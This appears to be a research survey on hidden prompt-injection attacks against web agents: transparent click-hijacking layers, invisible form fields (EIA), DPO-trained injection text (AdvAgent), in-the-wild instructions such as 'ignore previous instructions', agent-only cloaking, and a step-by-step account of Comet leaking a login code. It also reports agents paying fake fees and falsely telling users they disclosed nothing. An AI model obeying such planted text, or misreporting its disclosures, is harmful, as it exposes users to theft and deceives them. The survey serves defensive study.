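*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses this inequality in a different field and cites it as a known result in statistics. The inequality also applies to PUSV, which compares pairs of screenshots, if *P*<sub>1</sub> and *P*<sub>2</sub> describe the pairs.

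For example, suppose an imperfectly transparent layer left a visible trace in 3% of screenshots, and the trace never appeared without the layer. The distance would be 0.03, and a detector with a 2% false alarm rate could detect at most 5% of attacks. With a perfectly transparent layer the distance is zero, so the detection rate can't exceed the false alarm rate. A detector that cancelled every click would stop every attack, but it would also make the agent useless.

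Work on detecting AI-written text has reached the same limit. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) expresses it as a bound on AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. The best possible value is

1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a distance of zero this is 0.5, no better than guessing.

Collecting more samples helps only if there is some difference to detect. According to *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), if single samples have a distance of δ, then *n* independent samples have a distance of at least 1 − 2exp(−*n*δ²/2). With δ = 0.1, 600 samples raise the distance to 0.9. But if δ is zero, the distance stays zero for any *n*, so a hundred screenshots of the checkout page would not reveal the transparent layer. Even if the layer were slightly visible, the formula would be too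 optimistic, because screenshots taken moments apart aren't independent.

The argument doesn't apply to defences that use evidence other than screenshots. Jiang and colleagues propose a check that records new elements, changed attributes and layout shifts, which can occur even when the screenshot doesn't change. For this reason, Xu suggests adding a DOM fingerprint to PUSV.

### What a screenshot can still reveal

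The argument applies when the page looks the same with and without the attack at the moment of the check. A screenshot taken at another time, or after the agent has acted on the page, might show a difference.

The most obvious time to check is after the click. If the browser lands on an unfamiliar page or the order number is missing, the agent can warn the user. Outcomes can be a strong signal. In three of the task types that Cao and colleagues studied, a simple rule raised an alarm when a program achieved less than half its usual success. The rule missed 7% to 9% of failures, whereas the checks the agent had written into its own program missed 52% to 64%. But the rule works only when the program can observe the outcome. In another task, compiling a daily report, the program had no way to check whether its report was correct, so the researchers couldn't use the rule.

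A stolen order is closer to the subject of this report. The attacker receives the form and can send back a page that looks like the shop's normal confirmation. Even if the agent notices something wrong, the attacker already has the delivery address and any card details in the form.

An agent could test the page more safely by moving the pointer over "Place Order" without clicking, then taking a screenshot to check whether the button changes colour. Many buttons do this, but a transparent layer above the button would normally prevent it, because hit testing would select the layer instead. The two pages would then look different, so the bound would allow detection.

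Xu's trials didn't test this method, and it has clear weaknesses. Some buttons don't respond to the pointer, and an attacker's script could itself change the button's colour. If the attacker has changed only the form's destination, the pointer still reaches the real button, which responds normally.

The site itself may also look suspicious. A fake shop might have a strange name or poor-quality pictures, which a vision model could recognise even though it can't detect the layer. This wouldn't help against the malicious extension in Xu's scenario, which alters a genuine shop.

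Attacks on reading are different because the agent's own behaviour changes. If the agent follows a hidden instruction, later screenshots may show it opening an email program in the middle of a purchase. A monitor that knows the user's task could stop the agent there. However, the monitor would be responding to the effect of the hidden text, so it would have little time to stop an instruction that took effect in a single step.

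### The same limit in another visual defence

Xu extends the result for PUSV to "any visual-contrastive defense", meaning one that judges clicks by comparing images. The preprint tests only PUSV, but *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence whose design and results can be used to check the claim.

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its special permissions. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to agents that click on something other than the target they selected from a screenshot. The cause may be the model's poor aim, a falsified screenshot, or a change to the screen before the click.

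In ScreenSwap, their example of a falsified screenshot attack, malicious code in the agent's software swaps the pictures of two buttons before the model receives the screenshot. The model chooses "Acknowledge Alert", but the click lands on a button that resets an administrator's credentials. A check that takes its own screenshot can detect this, because the real screen differs from the one the model received.

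The defence checks each proposed click in two ways. Its image channel crops a 100-by-100-pixel square around the click point and compares it with reference pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. Its text channel compares the agent's written reasoning with descriptions of safe and dangerous actions. The basic version blocks the click if either channel finds a closer match among the restricted buttons or dangerous actions.

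Liu and colleagues tested the image channel on 260 real screenshots from 26 professional programs, each paired with one correct click and three wrong ones. It blocked 83.1% of the wrong clicks and 11.2% of the correct ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of wrong clicks it blocked with the share of its blocks that were justified, was 0.889. Blocking every click would have scored 0.857, because three-quarters of the clicks were wrong. The gap of 72 percentage points between the two blocking rates is better evidence that the channel works. In this test, the wrong buttons usually looked different from the right ones.

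Another test used 20 scenarios, half of them dangerous, with plain grey buttons such as "Send" and "Confirm". The buttons looked alike, and only the purpose of the click varied. The image channel blocked none of the 20, so its F1 score was 0. The text channel classified all of them correctly, but its task was fairly easy because the dangerous reasoning was explicit, for example about sending stolen API keys to an outside server.

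Liu and colleagues didn't test a transparent layer and don't claim to protect against changes between the screenshot and the click. Such a layer leaves the square around "Place Order" looking the same, so the image channel would give the same result with or without it. This supports Xu's claim that such a defence can't recognise the attack, but the interception rate needn't be near zero. If the channel treated every "Place Order" button as restricted, it would stop every attack and every genuine order. PUSV's rate was close to zero because PUSV seldom raises an alarm when the screen hasn't changed. The image channel blocked 11.2% of correct clicks in the test on real screenshots, so it might stop roughly that share of attacks by accident.

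The text channel also misses the transparent layer. The agent intends to place the order and writes that it is doing so, whether or not the layer is there. The visual and text channels therefore each receive the same input with or without the layer, so combining them doesn't help detect it.

The text channel has an advantage against attacks on what the agent reads, because a hidden instruction can change what the agent writes. Liu and colleagues simulated this by replacing the agent's reasoning with a dangerous intention in 50 cases. The channel caught all 50 and accepted 46 of 50 genuine examples. Real attacks may be harder to catch, since an agent that has accepted a hidden instruction as part of its task could describe the step as routine. The channel also depends heavily on its reference descriptions. It blocked every click when it was used alone on screenshots from professional programs,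 with one set of descriptions for all the programs. The instructions for those screenshots had no clear division into safe and dangerous.

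## Invisible form fields that collect personal data

A transparent element can also collect what an agent types. Liao, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EIA*, using saved copies of real websites. In their Environmental Injection Attack, the attacker adds an invisible form field and a short instruction to get the agent to enter personal data there instead of in the real field. The most successful version obtained single items, such as a name or an email address, in 70% of trials. The attack never obtained the user's whole request while the field stayed invisible.

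These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Later tests on newer models found lower success rates, although they measured something slightly different.

### How the agent chose a field

The agent was SeeAct, a research framework that takes each step in two stages. In action generation, the model gets only a screenshot and describes the next action in words. In action grounding, it gets that description, the screenshot and text from the page's HTML, and picks the element to use.

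Let *i* be the screenshot, *h* the HTML, *T* the user's task and *A* the actions so far. The description *d* and the final action *a* are then

*d* = π<sub>1</sub>(*i*, *T*, *A*) and *a* = π<sub>2</sub>(*i*, *h*, *d*, *T*, *A*).

An invisible field changes *h* but not *i*, so it can only affect action grounding.

In one example, a user wants to buy a digital gift card from the retailer GameStop. The attacker adds a transparent field near "Recipient Name", with a sentence saying that the recipient's name belongs there. The agent correctly decides to enter the name, but finds two suitable fields in the HTML and picks the attacker's. It can pick a transparent field because it chooses an element from a list, not a point on the screen.

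A script waits until the agent has stopped typing for one second, then sends the name to the attacker and removes the field from the DOM. The agent then moves on to the email address.

Liao and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the page's HTML but doesn't know the user's task. The attacker might be a dishonest developer on the site's staff or someone who has compromised a code library the site uses.

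### Success rates for single items

The test set had 177 steps involving personal data, taken from Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. An attack succeeded if the agent picked the injected field and typed text that almost exactly matched the correct data.

Liao and colleagues tried three kinds of field:

- a new form with the instruction in its text;
- a new form with the instruction in its aria-label, an attribute that gives screen readers a name for an element but doesn't appear on the screen; and
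- a copy of the real field, with the instruction in an attribute of that kind.

They placed each one at eight positions in the DOM: three at increasing distances above the real field, three below it, and one each at the top and bottom of the page. The table gives the average success rate over these positions, with the highest rate in brackets.

| Model | Steps correct without an attack | Form, instruction in text | Form, instruction in label | Copied field |
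|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 45% (67%) | 44% (58%) | 38% (70%) |
| Llava-1.6-Qwen-72B | 55% | 35% (49%) | 22% (41%) | 18% (43%) |
| Llava-1.6-Mistral-7B | 10% | 11% (16%) | 6% (8%) | 5% (9%) |

The copied field was the most sensitive to position. With GPT-4V, it succeeded in 70% of trials when placed just above the real field, but in only 25% when placed just below it. Liao and colleagues think the model tends to choose whichever field it reads first. The form with the instruction in its text succeeded about equally often in both positions, at 67% above and 66% below. At the bottom of the page, none of the three succeeded in more than 18% of trials.

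Liao and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. The table supports this only weakly, because the attack depends on the model being able to do the task. A model that gets 10% of ordinary steps right will rarely type the correct name into any field. Relative to its normal performance, the 72-billion-parameter Llava model was no better than GPT-4V at resisting the form with the instruction in its text.

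### Stealing the whole request

The other target was the user's full instruction to the agent. For a flight booking, this might include the route, the date and an email address.

This is the more important test because an attacker who controls the page doesn't need EIA to get a single item. An ordinary script could copy the name from the real field as the agent types it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that EIA is different because it can capture the whole request, which a person browsing the site would never type into the page.

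With a fully transparent field, the attack's success rate was 0% for all three models. The agent often picked the attacker's field but typed only the name or other expected item. It had already chosen this text during action generation, from a screenshot that looked normal.

The researchers then raised the opacity to 20%, so the instruction appeared faintly in the screenshot. GPT-4V now gave away the full request in 16% of trials at the best position, while the other two models stayed at 0%. Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4V being better at reading text in images and following instructions.

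Black text at 20% opacity on a white page appears light grey (204 out of 255). A person could see it, and a detector that examined the screenshot could detect it. PUSV would probably miss it, because the text is there from the start and so appears in both screenshots.

The 70% figure therefore concerns data that the attacker could have obtained without EIA. For data that the attacker could obtain only through EIA, the highest success rate was 16%, and the attack left a visible trace.

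### What the screen showed

The table follows the fully transparent attack through the gift-card example. Some entries are inferences from how browsers draw transparent fields.

| Moment | In the document | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| The page loads | An extra field near "Recipient Name" | The normal page, sometimes with an odd gap |
| The agent describes its next step | No change | No change |
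| The agent types the name | The name goes into the extra field | "Recipient Name" stays empty |
| One second after typing stops | A script sends the name away and removes the field | Any gap closes |
| The agent continues | The extra field is gone | The agent turns to the email address |

A transparent field still takes up space on the page. Liao and colleagues inserted most fields automatically, which sometimes left a noticeable white strip. An appendix to their preprint, *EIA* (2024), shows five pages where the field fits almost perfectly. Four of them needed only one of the standard positions, while the GameStop page needed manual adjustments. The attack worked on four of the five pages.

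The empty "Recipient Name" field is a better clue, since the agent has just reported filling it in. A screenshot taken after typing could reveal the problem, but the attacker might already have the name by then. A more careful attacker could remove the clue by copying the name into the real field.

Liao and colleagues found that the agent usually carried on normally after the theft, but they checked only the next step. Because they used saved pages, their results don't show whether a live site would have rejected the form for its missing name.

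### Scanners, filters and warnings

The researchers submitted the altered pages to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which flagged none of them. They explain that such tools look for malicious code, whereas EIA inserts ordinary sentences. This explanation is incomplete, because the attack also needs a script to send the data away. But many legitimate pages have scripts that send typed text to a server, so that behaviour alone may not look suspicious.

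Removing every transparent element before the agent reads the page would stop this version of EIA, but websites also use transparent elements for animations and for controls that appear later. Some also use hidden elements to catch bots. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer online surveys, describes survey questions that people can't see but agents can read in the HTML.

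Warning the agent made almost no difference. Liao and colleagues tried three warnings, each telling it to beware of prompt injection and rely on the screenshot. They suggest the warnings failed because the hidden instruction looked like normal guidance for filling in a form.

Prompt-injection detectors have the same difficulty. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them on attacks against web agents, including 248 pieces of text from EIA. Only 62 of these contained an explicit instruction. The other 186 didn't change the screenshot, so the researchers left them out of the image tests. Some detectors caught explicit instructions with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed on attacks without them.

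### People watching the screen

Liao and colleagues discuss human supervision but didn't test it with participants. They expect a careful observer to notice faint text or an odd gap, but not a well-fitted invisible field. A user who doesn't scroll down might also miss faint text at the bottom of a page. They suggest requiring permission before an agent enters personal data, but note that someone who is driving can't supervise an agent booking a flight.

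Asking the user for permission would help only if the request showed where the data was going. In EIA, the agent's description of its action is correct, so a request to enter the name under "Recipient Name" would look harmless.

Studies with people have used visible tricks, which should be easier to notice than hidden fields. For *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 39 people the same manipulated web tasks as a group of agents. The participants did the tasks themselves rather than supervising an agent, and 97.4% accepted privacy policies that contained malicious terms.

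*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested supervision more directly, using dark patterns, which are manipulative designs such as boxes ticked in advance. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Compared with working alone, the share who avoided the trick under supervision rose for 10 of the 16 patterns, stayed the same for four and fell for two. The paper's text gives 14 improvements, but its table doesn't support that number. For boxes ticked in advance, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%.

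Some of this improvement probably came from Operator itself. In an earlier test without participants, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask its user about the other five. Between 25% and 82% of the supervising participants avoided each of those five. Participants almost always examined an explicit request for confirmation, but evidently some still fell for the tricks.

Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the item the agent had selected and missed manipulation elsewhere on the page. An invisible field would be even harder to notice.

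Users also cannot rely on the agent to report what it has disclosed. In *AgentTell* (2026), agents carried private information from one website to another and revealed it through ordinary choices, without any hidden text. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing.

### Training a model to write hidden text

Hidden text can also change what an agent enters in a genuine field. In *AdvAgent*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write such text. They called the method AdvWeb in the paper's first version (October 2024) and AdvAgent in the version published at a machine learning conference in 2025.

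In the main example, a user asks SeeAct to buy Microsoft shares. The attacker puts a hidden instruction in an attribute of the page, and the agent types "NVIDIA" into the correct box. The method requires the page to look the same before and after the instruction is added.

The training had four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote ten candidate instructions for each training task, with a placeholder for the attacker's choice of target.
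2. The researchers inserted each candidate into the page and recorded whether the agent obeyed it.
3. They trained a smaller model, Mistral-7B, to imitate the candidates that had worked.
4. They trained it further on pairs of successful and failed candidates, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

For a successful text *q*<sup>+</sup> and a failed text *q*<sup>−</sup>, DPO minimises

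−log σ(β[*r*(*q*<sup>+</sup>) − *r*(*q*<sup>−</sup>)]), where *r*(*q*) = log[π(*q*|*h*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*q*|*h*)].

Here π is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is its version after step 3. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far π may move from π<sub>ref</sub>. The loss falls when successful texts become more likely relative to failed ones than they were under π<sub>ref</sub>. The average success rate was 69.5% with imitation alone, and DPO raised it to 97.5%.

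That figure is for GPT-4V on 200 test tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking. Against Gemini 1.5, the rate was 99.8%. When the researchers replaced the target in successful texts, for example with another company, 98.5% of the altered texts still worked. The success rate stayed at 88.8% or higher when the agent's prompt included warnings.

The texts were less reliable when their position or the target model changed. Moving them from after the target element to before it reduced success to 71.0% overall and 26% on finance sites. Texts that had worked against GPT-4V succeeded against Gemini 1.5 in only 18% of cases, so an attacker would normally need to train the texts against the model the agent uses.

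Liao and colleagues explain EIA's 0% for the whole request by saying that the agent had already chosen what to type during action generation, when it saw a normal screenshot. But AdvAgent changed what the agent typed in the same framework, also without changing the screenshot. AdvAgent may have succeeded because it optimised its text against the agent, or because it is easier to make an agent replace one company name with another than with a whole request. Either way, choosing the text from a clean screenshot doesn't reliably protect an agent that later reads the HTML.

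But AdvAgent is easier to detect on screen than EIA. The agent types into the real box, so "NVIDIA" is visible before the order goes through. A person or monitor that knew the user's request could stop the order. Xu, Kang and colleagues scored individual steps, so their results don't show how often the agent would have corrected itself after seeing the next screenshot.

### Later tests on newer agents

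*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tests both attacks on newer models. It also introduces an attack of the same name, in which a language model builds a library of strategies and revises them based on the results. The table gives average success rates against SeeAct on 600 tasks.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | 34.8% | 27.9% | 14.9% |
| AdvAgent | 43.6% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
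| Genesis | 53.0% | 44.9% | 24.0% |

Each attack succeeded less than half as often against GPT-5 as against GPT-4o. The model under attack helped write the attacks, so GPT-5's lower figures could partly reflect weaker attacks. But the original EIA uses fixed wording, and its success rate fell about as much as the others', which suggests that GPT-5 was more resistant. Rates were two to seven percentage points lower against another agent, WebExperT.

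The figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. Zhang, He and colleagues tested whether an attack could change a value that the agent entered, even for EIA, which was originally designed to steal data. They also counted an attack on a task as successful if any of ten attempts worked, so AdvAgent's success rate per attempt against GPT-5 could be anywhere from 2% to 20%. The tests date from October 2025 and don't cover the newest models.

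Other ways of stealing private data worked better on some newer agents. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) reports success rates above 80% against undefended Browser-Use and Agent-E agents. These attacks inserted instructions into retrieved content or the agent's stored plan rather than using invisible form fields. Unlike the warnings in the EIA experiments, defensive prompts made attacks through retrieved content much less successful on Agent-E, but they didn't stop attacks on the stored plan.

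*Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) calls it often unrealistic to assume that an attacker can alter a page's HTML. On Android phones, the separation of apps makes invisible HTML changes largely infeasible for outsiders without special privileges, according to *MobileProbe* (2026).

Some later attacks need less access. *AdInject* (2025) delivers its instructions through online adverts and reports success rates that often exceed 60%. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on web agents, uses ordinary posts, pop-ups, notices and adverts. These attacks are more realistic for an attacker who doesn't control the site, but their content appears on the screen, where a screenshot-based defence could find it.

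## Hidden instructions found on live websites

Researchers have found hidden instructions to AI systems on thousands of live web pages. Most are meant to spoil the AI's output or stop it from using the page's content, but a few are meant to make it send money or recommend a fraudulent site. When the security company Zscaler tested one such page on 26 models, four made the payment, but the published reports don't document a theft from a real user.

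### A false licence fee

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. In the first, a site offers documentation for a fake Python library. The attacker filled the page with search keywords, so an agent looking for help with the library is likely to find it.

The page contains hidden text falsely claiming that a $3 developer licence fixes an error about a missing key. The claim appears in an element positioned far to the left of the visible area and in a block of JSON-LD, a format that sites use to describe themselves to search engines. The site accepts card payments through the payment company Stripe, or about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, a script displays a fake key.

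On screen, the page looks like ordinary documentation with payment options. A screenshot would therefore show the request for money but not the instructions to the agent.

Zscaler built an agent with tools for browsing and paying, and ran it in a closed test environment with no real money and no spending limit. The four models that paid were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

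This shows that the page can deceive an agent, but not how much the hidden text contributed, because the visible page also contains a request for payment and Zscaler reports no comparison with a version that lacked the hidden text. Zscaler also doesn't report how many times each model faced the page, so 4 in 26 is the share of models that paid, not the chance of payment on any one visit. A spending limit might not have stopped a $3 fee, but asking the user to approve every payment would have given them a chance to refuse.

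The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site's fee. Zscaler suggests that these payments came from earlier attacks, so they aren't evidence that an agent paid. The attacker seems to have planned a series, since one GitHub account links to ten similar sites.

### An imitation of DeBank

The second campaign copies DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a web address ending in ".auction". The page's JSON-LD names the real DeBank site as the publisher. Hidden text near the bottom tells AI models to ignore their previous instructions and rank the page first for searches such as "DeBank Login" and "Is DeBank safe?". It also tells them not to mention the word "Auction".

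Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites they would trust for DeBank. The answers depended on what else the models could read:

- When they also had the official site, none accepted the imitation.
- When they had the imitation and other web sources, but not the official address, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- When they had only the imitation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

The test varied the other sources but not the hidden text, so it is better evidence that a trusted reference helps than that hidden instructions work. The two models might have accepted the imitation because of its false metadata or copied content. A screenshot would be little help to an agent here because a good copy looks like the original, and the web address is a better clue.

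### How common these instructions are

Khodayari and colleagues provide the most detailed count. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The search covered 1.2 billion addresses and found 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, such as those in tutorials about prompt injection. The remaining 12,075 were on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

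Results from two search services for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts (roughly, individual sites). Much of this is repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions. One host had 1,262 copies of a template that tells the AI to send users to a particular site.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) also used Common Crawl. The researchers searched for known phrases, then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each match seemed out of place on its page. People then reviewed the results. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

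Google gives neither the number of cases nor their share of all pages, so the 32% increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Common Crawl's monthly editions contain between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for the differences in size. The figure suggests growth, but it's weak evidence about the scale of the problem.

Both searches missed most social media and relied on known phrases. An instruction written as ordinary documentation, such as the false licence fee, might contain none of those phrases, and a transparent layer over a button contains no text. The counts are therefore a minimum for attacks that use text agents read, and they don't measure how common attacks that hijack clicks are.

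### What the instructions ask for

About 58% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found are meant to disrupt the AI, often by making it return random numbers. Others are defensive, including 4,093 meant to protect personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 designed to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Only 13 are meant to extract secrets.

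Google found a similar mixture of pranks and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI systems away. One site directs AI readers to a page that sends an endless stream of text. The few attempts at data theft were simple, and Google thought a command to delete the user's files was unlikely to work.

Security companies describe similar finds in more alarming terms. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for the company Forcepoint, includes one payload that tells the AI to send $5,000 through PayPal and another that tells it to delete files, but others ask for a poem about corn or the repeated word "cows". One page tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", a common term for the hidden answer in a hacking competition, so it may belong to an exercise. Another page's source contains the label "AI funnies", which Sewani takes for a disguise but which could mark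 a joke.

Sewani also argues that shared wording across sites suggests organised tools, but people copying a well-known prank would produce the same pattern. Zscaler's ten linked sites are stronger evidence of organisation, though only on a small scale.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 cases and gives percentages for a larger collection whose size it doesn't state. The aim was irrelevant output in 28.6% of that collection, data destruction in 14.2% and an unauthorised payment in 6.2%. Several sites appear in more than one report, so adding the companies' cases together would count some sites twice. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both include the $5,000 request, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a site that tries to make agents buy running shoes.

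Unit 42's most elaborate example is an advert for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. The page contains 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. The attacker used many hiding methods, presumably so that at least one would work. A script assembles some of the text after a delay, so a scanner that reads only the original HTML would miss it.

A reviewer that used only screenshots would see the scam but not most of these instructions. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advert checker in actual use.

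### Hiding places and agent inputs

The table shows which agent inputs would contain an instruction hidden by each method. The last column gives the number of cases Khodayari and colleagues found, and the other entries are inferences from how browsers and common text extractors work.

| Hiding method | HTML | Text extracted from HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
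| Tiny text | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | 1,358 |
| Text in or near the background colour | Yes | Yes | Usually | Not if the colours match | 2,397 |
| Text positioned far off-screen | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | 20 |
| Element the browser does not draw | Yes | Often | No | No | 281 |
| Comment | Yes | Usually not | No | No | 675 |
| Page metadata | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | No | 221 |
| JSON-LD and similar data | Yes | Usually not | No | No | 1,716 |
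| HTTP header | No | No | No | No | 7,887 |

Just over half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, which are lines of information that the server sends before the page. Headers are outside the DOM, so these instructions aren't hidden DOM injection, and they reach a model only if the agent passes on the server's whole response.

In one of Sewani's cases, the page hides its text from the screen but also marks it with an attribute that removes it from the accessibility tree. Sewani describes this as an attack through the accessibility layer, but an agent that reads only that tree wouldn't receive the text.

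In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues reopened the pages that had instructions in ordinary HTML elements. Of the 2,939 instructions that were still there, they classified 92% as hidden. Many were hidden by several methods at once. Full transparency, the method used in the EIA experiments on form fields, accounted for only 20 cases.

Unit 42's results look very different, with 37.8% of cases in visible text. Another 19.8% were in HTML attributes (18.6% in Unit 42's chart) and 16.9% in elements that the browser doesn't draw. Text shrunk to nothing made up 6.5%, text in the background colour 4.9% and off-screen text 3.5%.

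Part of the gap probably comes from definitions. Khodayari and colleagues treat text as hidden if its contrast with the background is below 4.5, a threshold from web accessibility guidelines. The contrast ratio is

(*L*<sub>1</sub> + 0.05) / (*L*<sub>2</sub> + 0.05),

where *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>2</sub> are the luminances of the lighter and darker colours, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Medium grey text has a luminance of about 0.216, so on a white page the ratio is 1.05/0.266, or 3.9. Most people could read that text, but it would count as hidden.

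Khodayari and colleagues also count 1,802 cases of text outside the visible part of the page. Some of these may be ordinary text a user would reach by scrolling. Unit 42, by contrast, classifies a line in a page footer as visible. The 92% figure therefore overstates how much of this text a screenshot would miss, especially if the screenshot covers the full page.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models. Each model had to summarise the pages from four kinds of input, making 5,200 runs. The researchers checked by hand whether the model had followed the hidden instruction instead.

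| Input | Runs in which the model obeyed | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Accessibility-style snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Whole server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed the hidden instructions 8% of the time when they received extracted text. Closed-weight models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, followed them in 0.6% of runs across all inputs. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as an attack but followed it anyway.

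Khodayari and colleagues argue that HTML and snapshots protect models by preserving clues that the text is hidden. Some of the difference may have a simpler cause. Snapshots leave out comments and elements that the browser doesn't draw, so some instructions may never have reached the model. The low rates for HTML and whole responses are also partly due to pages that were too long for some models to process.

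These rates are for crude instructions and a task that involved no actions. Zscaler's payment page may be more persuasive because the fee looks like a step in the user's task. The EIA paper gives a similar explanation for why warnings failed to protect the agent it tested. Neither test shows how often attacks succeed against people's own agents, and a count of infected pages can't either.

The sources also have commercial interests. Zscaler, Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against these attacks and promote it in their reports. This gives them a reason to choose alarming examples and to treat jokes as threats, though it doesn't make the cases false. Google sells AI agents, so it may have the opposite incentive.

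### Pages that only agents receive

All these searches rely on a site sending the same page to everyone. A site that uses cloaking sends different pages to different visitors. Dishonest site owners have long used cloaking to show search engines one page and people another.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, describes how a site could use cloaking to create a "parallel-poisoned web" that only AI agents see:

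1. An agent requests a page from the attacker's server.
2. The server looks for signs of an agent. These include the name that the browser sends with its request, an internet address belonging to a data centre, and properties that automation tools set in the browser.
3. If the visitor seems to be an agent, the server sends the malicious page. People, known security scanners and unidentified visitors get the harmless one.

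SPLX, an AI security company, describes a single rule that serves a different page whenever a visitor identifies itself as ChatGPT. According to The Hacker News (2025), the technique works on crawlers from both ChatGPT and Perplexity.

Zychlinski tested the idea on an internal site with documentation for programmers. People saw the documentation, but agents got a page with instructions to prove their identity using a private key stored on the user's computer to get the real documentation. The attack worked on Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski doesn't report the number of trials.

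In this test, a screenshot of the agent's page might have revealed the request for the key, but a screenshot from the user's own browser would have shown only documentation. The malicious page could also look identical to the harmless one and contain hidden text, in which case neither screenshot would help.

Cloaking also makes a site hard to check after an incident. A user who opens the page in an ordinary browser gets the harmless version, and so does a scanner whose address the server recognises. Help Net Security's *Stealthy attack serves poisoned web pages only to AI agents* contrasts this with hidden text on a page served to everyone, which security systems can still detect.

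Instructions may be gone by a second visit even if the site doesn't use cloaking. When Khodayari and colleagues returned in January, about 34% of the instructions in ordinary HTML elements had disappeared, including some in job adverts that had expired. The researchers also reopened pages in a normal browser window in case a site was hiding text from automated browsers, but this wouldn't reveal instructions that a site shows only to AI agents.

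Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a hidden instruction at that time. This figure covers only sites that showed the text to an ordinary crawler, so it may not apply to cloaked pages.

A scanner would have a better chance if it imitated an agent. Zychlinski points to PhishParrot, a system that changes its apparent identity to get phishing sites to reveal their malicious pages. Agents could also vary their identifying features to blend in with human visitors, or remove hidden elements before the model reads the page. The most reliable evidence for investigating an incident would be a copy of the page the agent itself received, including both the HTML and the screenshot.

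## Hidden instructions against commercial AI browsers

Several companies now offer browsers with a built-in agent that can act on any site where the user is logged in. In 2025, researchers got Perplexity's Comet to reveal a user's email address and a login code when the user had asked only for a summary of a page. The instructions were in a comment whose text didn't show on the screen. In 2026, other researchers got OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas to send phishing messages to a user's WhatsApp contacts, but the text that caused this was apparently visible.

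Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against attacks that used hidden form fields. It reported that new safeguards cut the success rate of a group of browser-specific attacks from 35.7% to 0%. Its later posts about the extension give a single figure for hidden and visible attacks combined.

### From a page summary to the user's inbox

Brave, which makes a competing browser, published the Comet attack in August 2025. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe the demonstration step by step:

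1. The user opened a Reddit post. One comment contained the attacker's instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.
2. The user clicked Comet's button for summarising the page.
3. The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and found the email address.
4. It used the address to request a one-time login code from Perplexity, through a variant of the site's web address that got around the existing login.
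5. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
6. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. The user did nothing after step 2.

Comet gave its model part of the page's content together with the user's request, without distinguishing between them. The spoiler tag covered the words on the screen, but the model still received them. A screenshot wouldn't have shown the words, but it would have shown that the comment contained covered text, which makes the attack slightly less hidden than one with a transparent element.

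The attacker didn't need to control Reddit's code, because the site's own spoiler feature hid the text. The browser's same-origin policy didn't stop the attack, since the agent acts as the user on every site.

Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a fix two days later, but Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the attack no longer worked, and Brave published its report a week later. Brave then added a note saying that further tests had shown that Perplexity still had not fully fixed the problem, and that Brave had reported it again.

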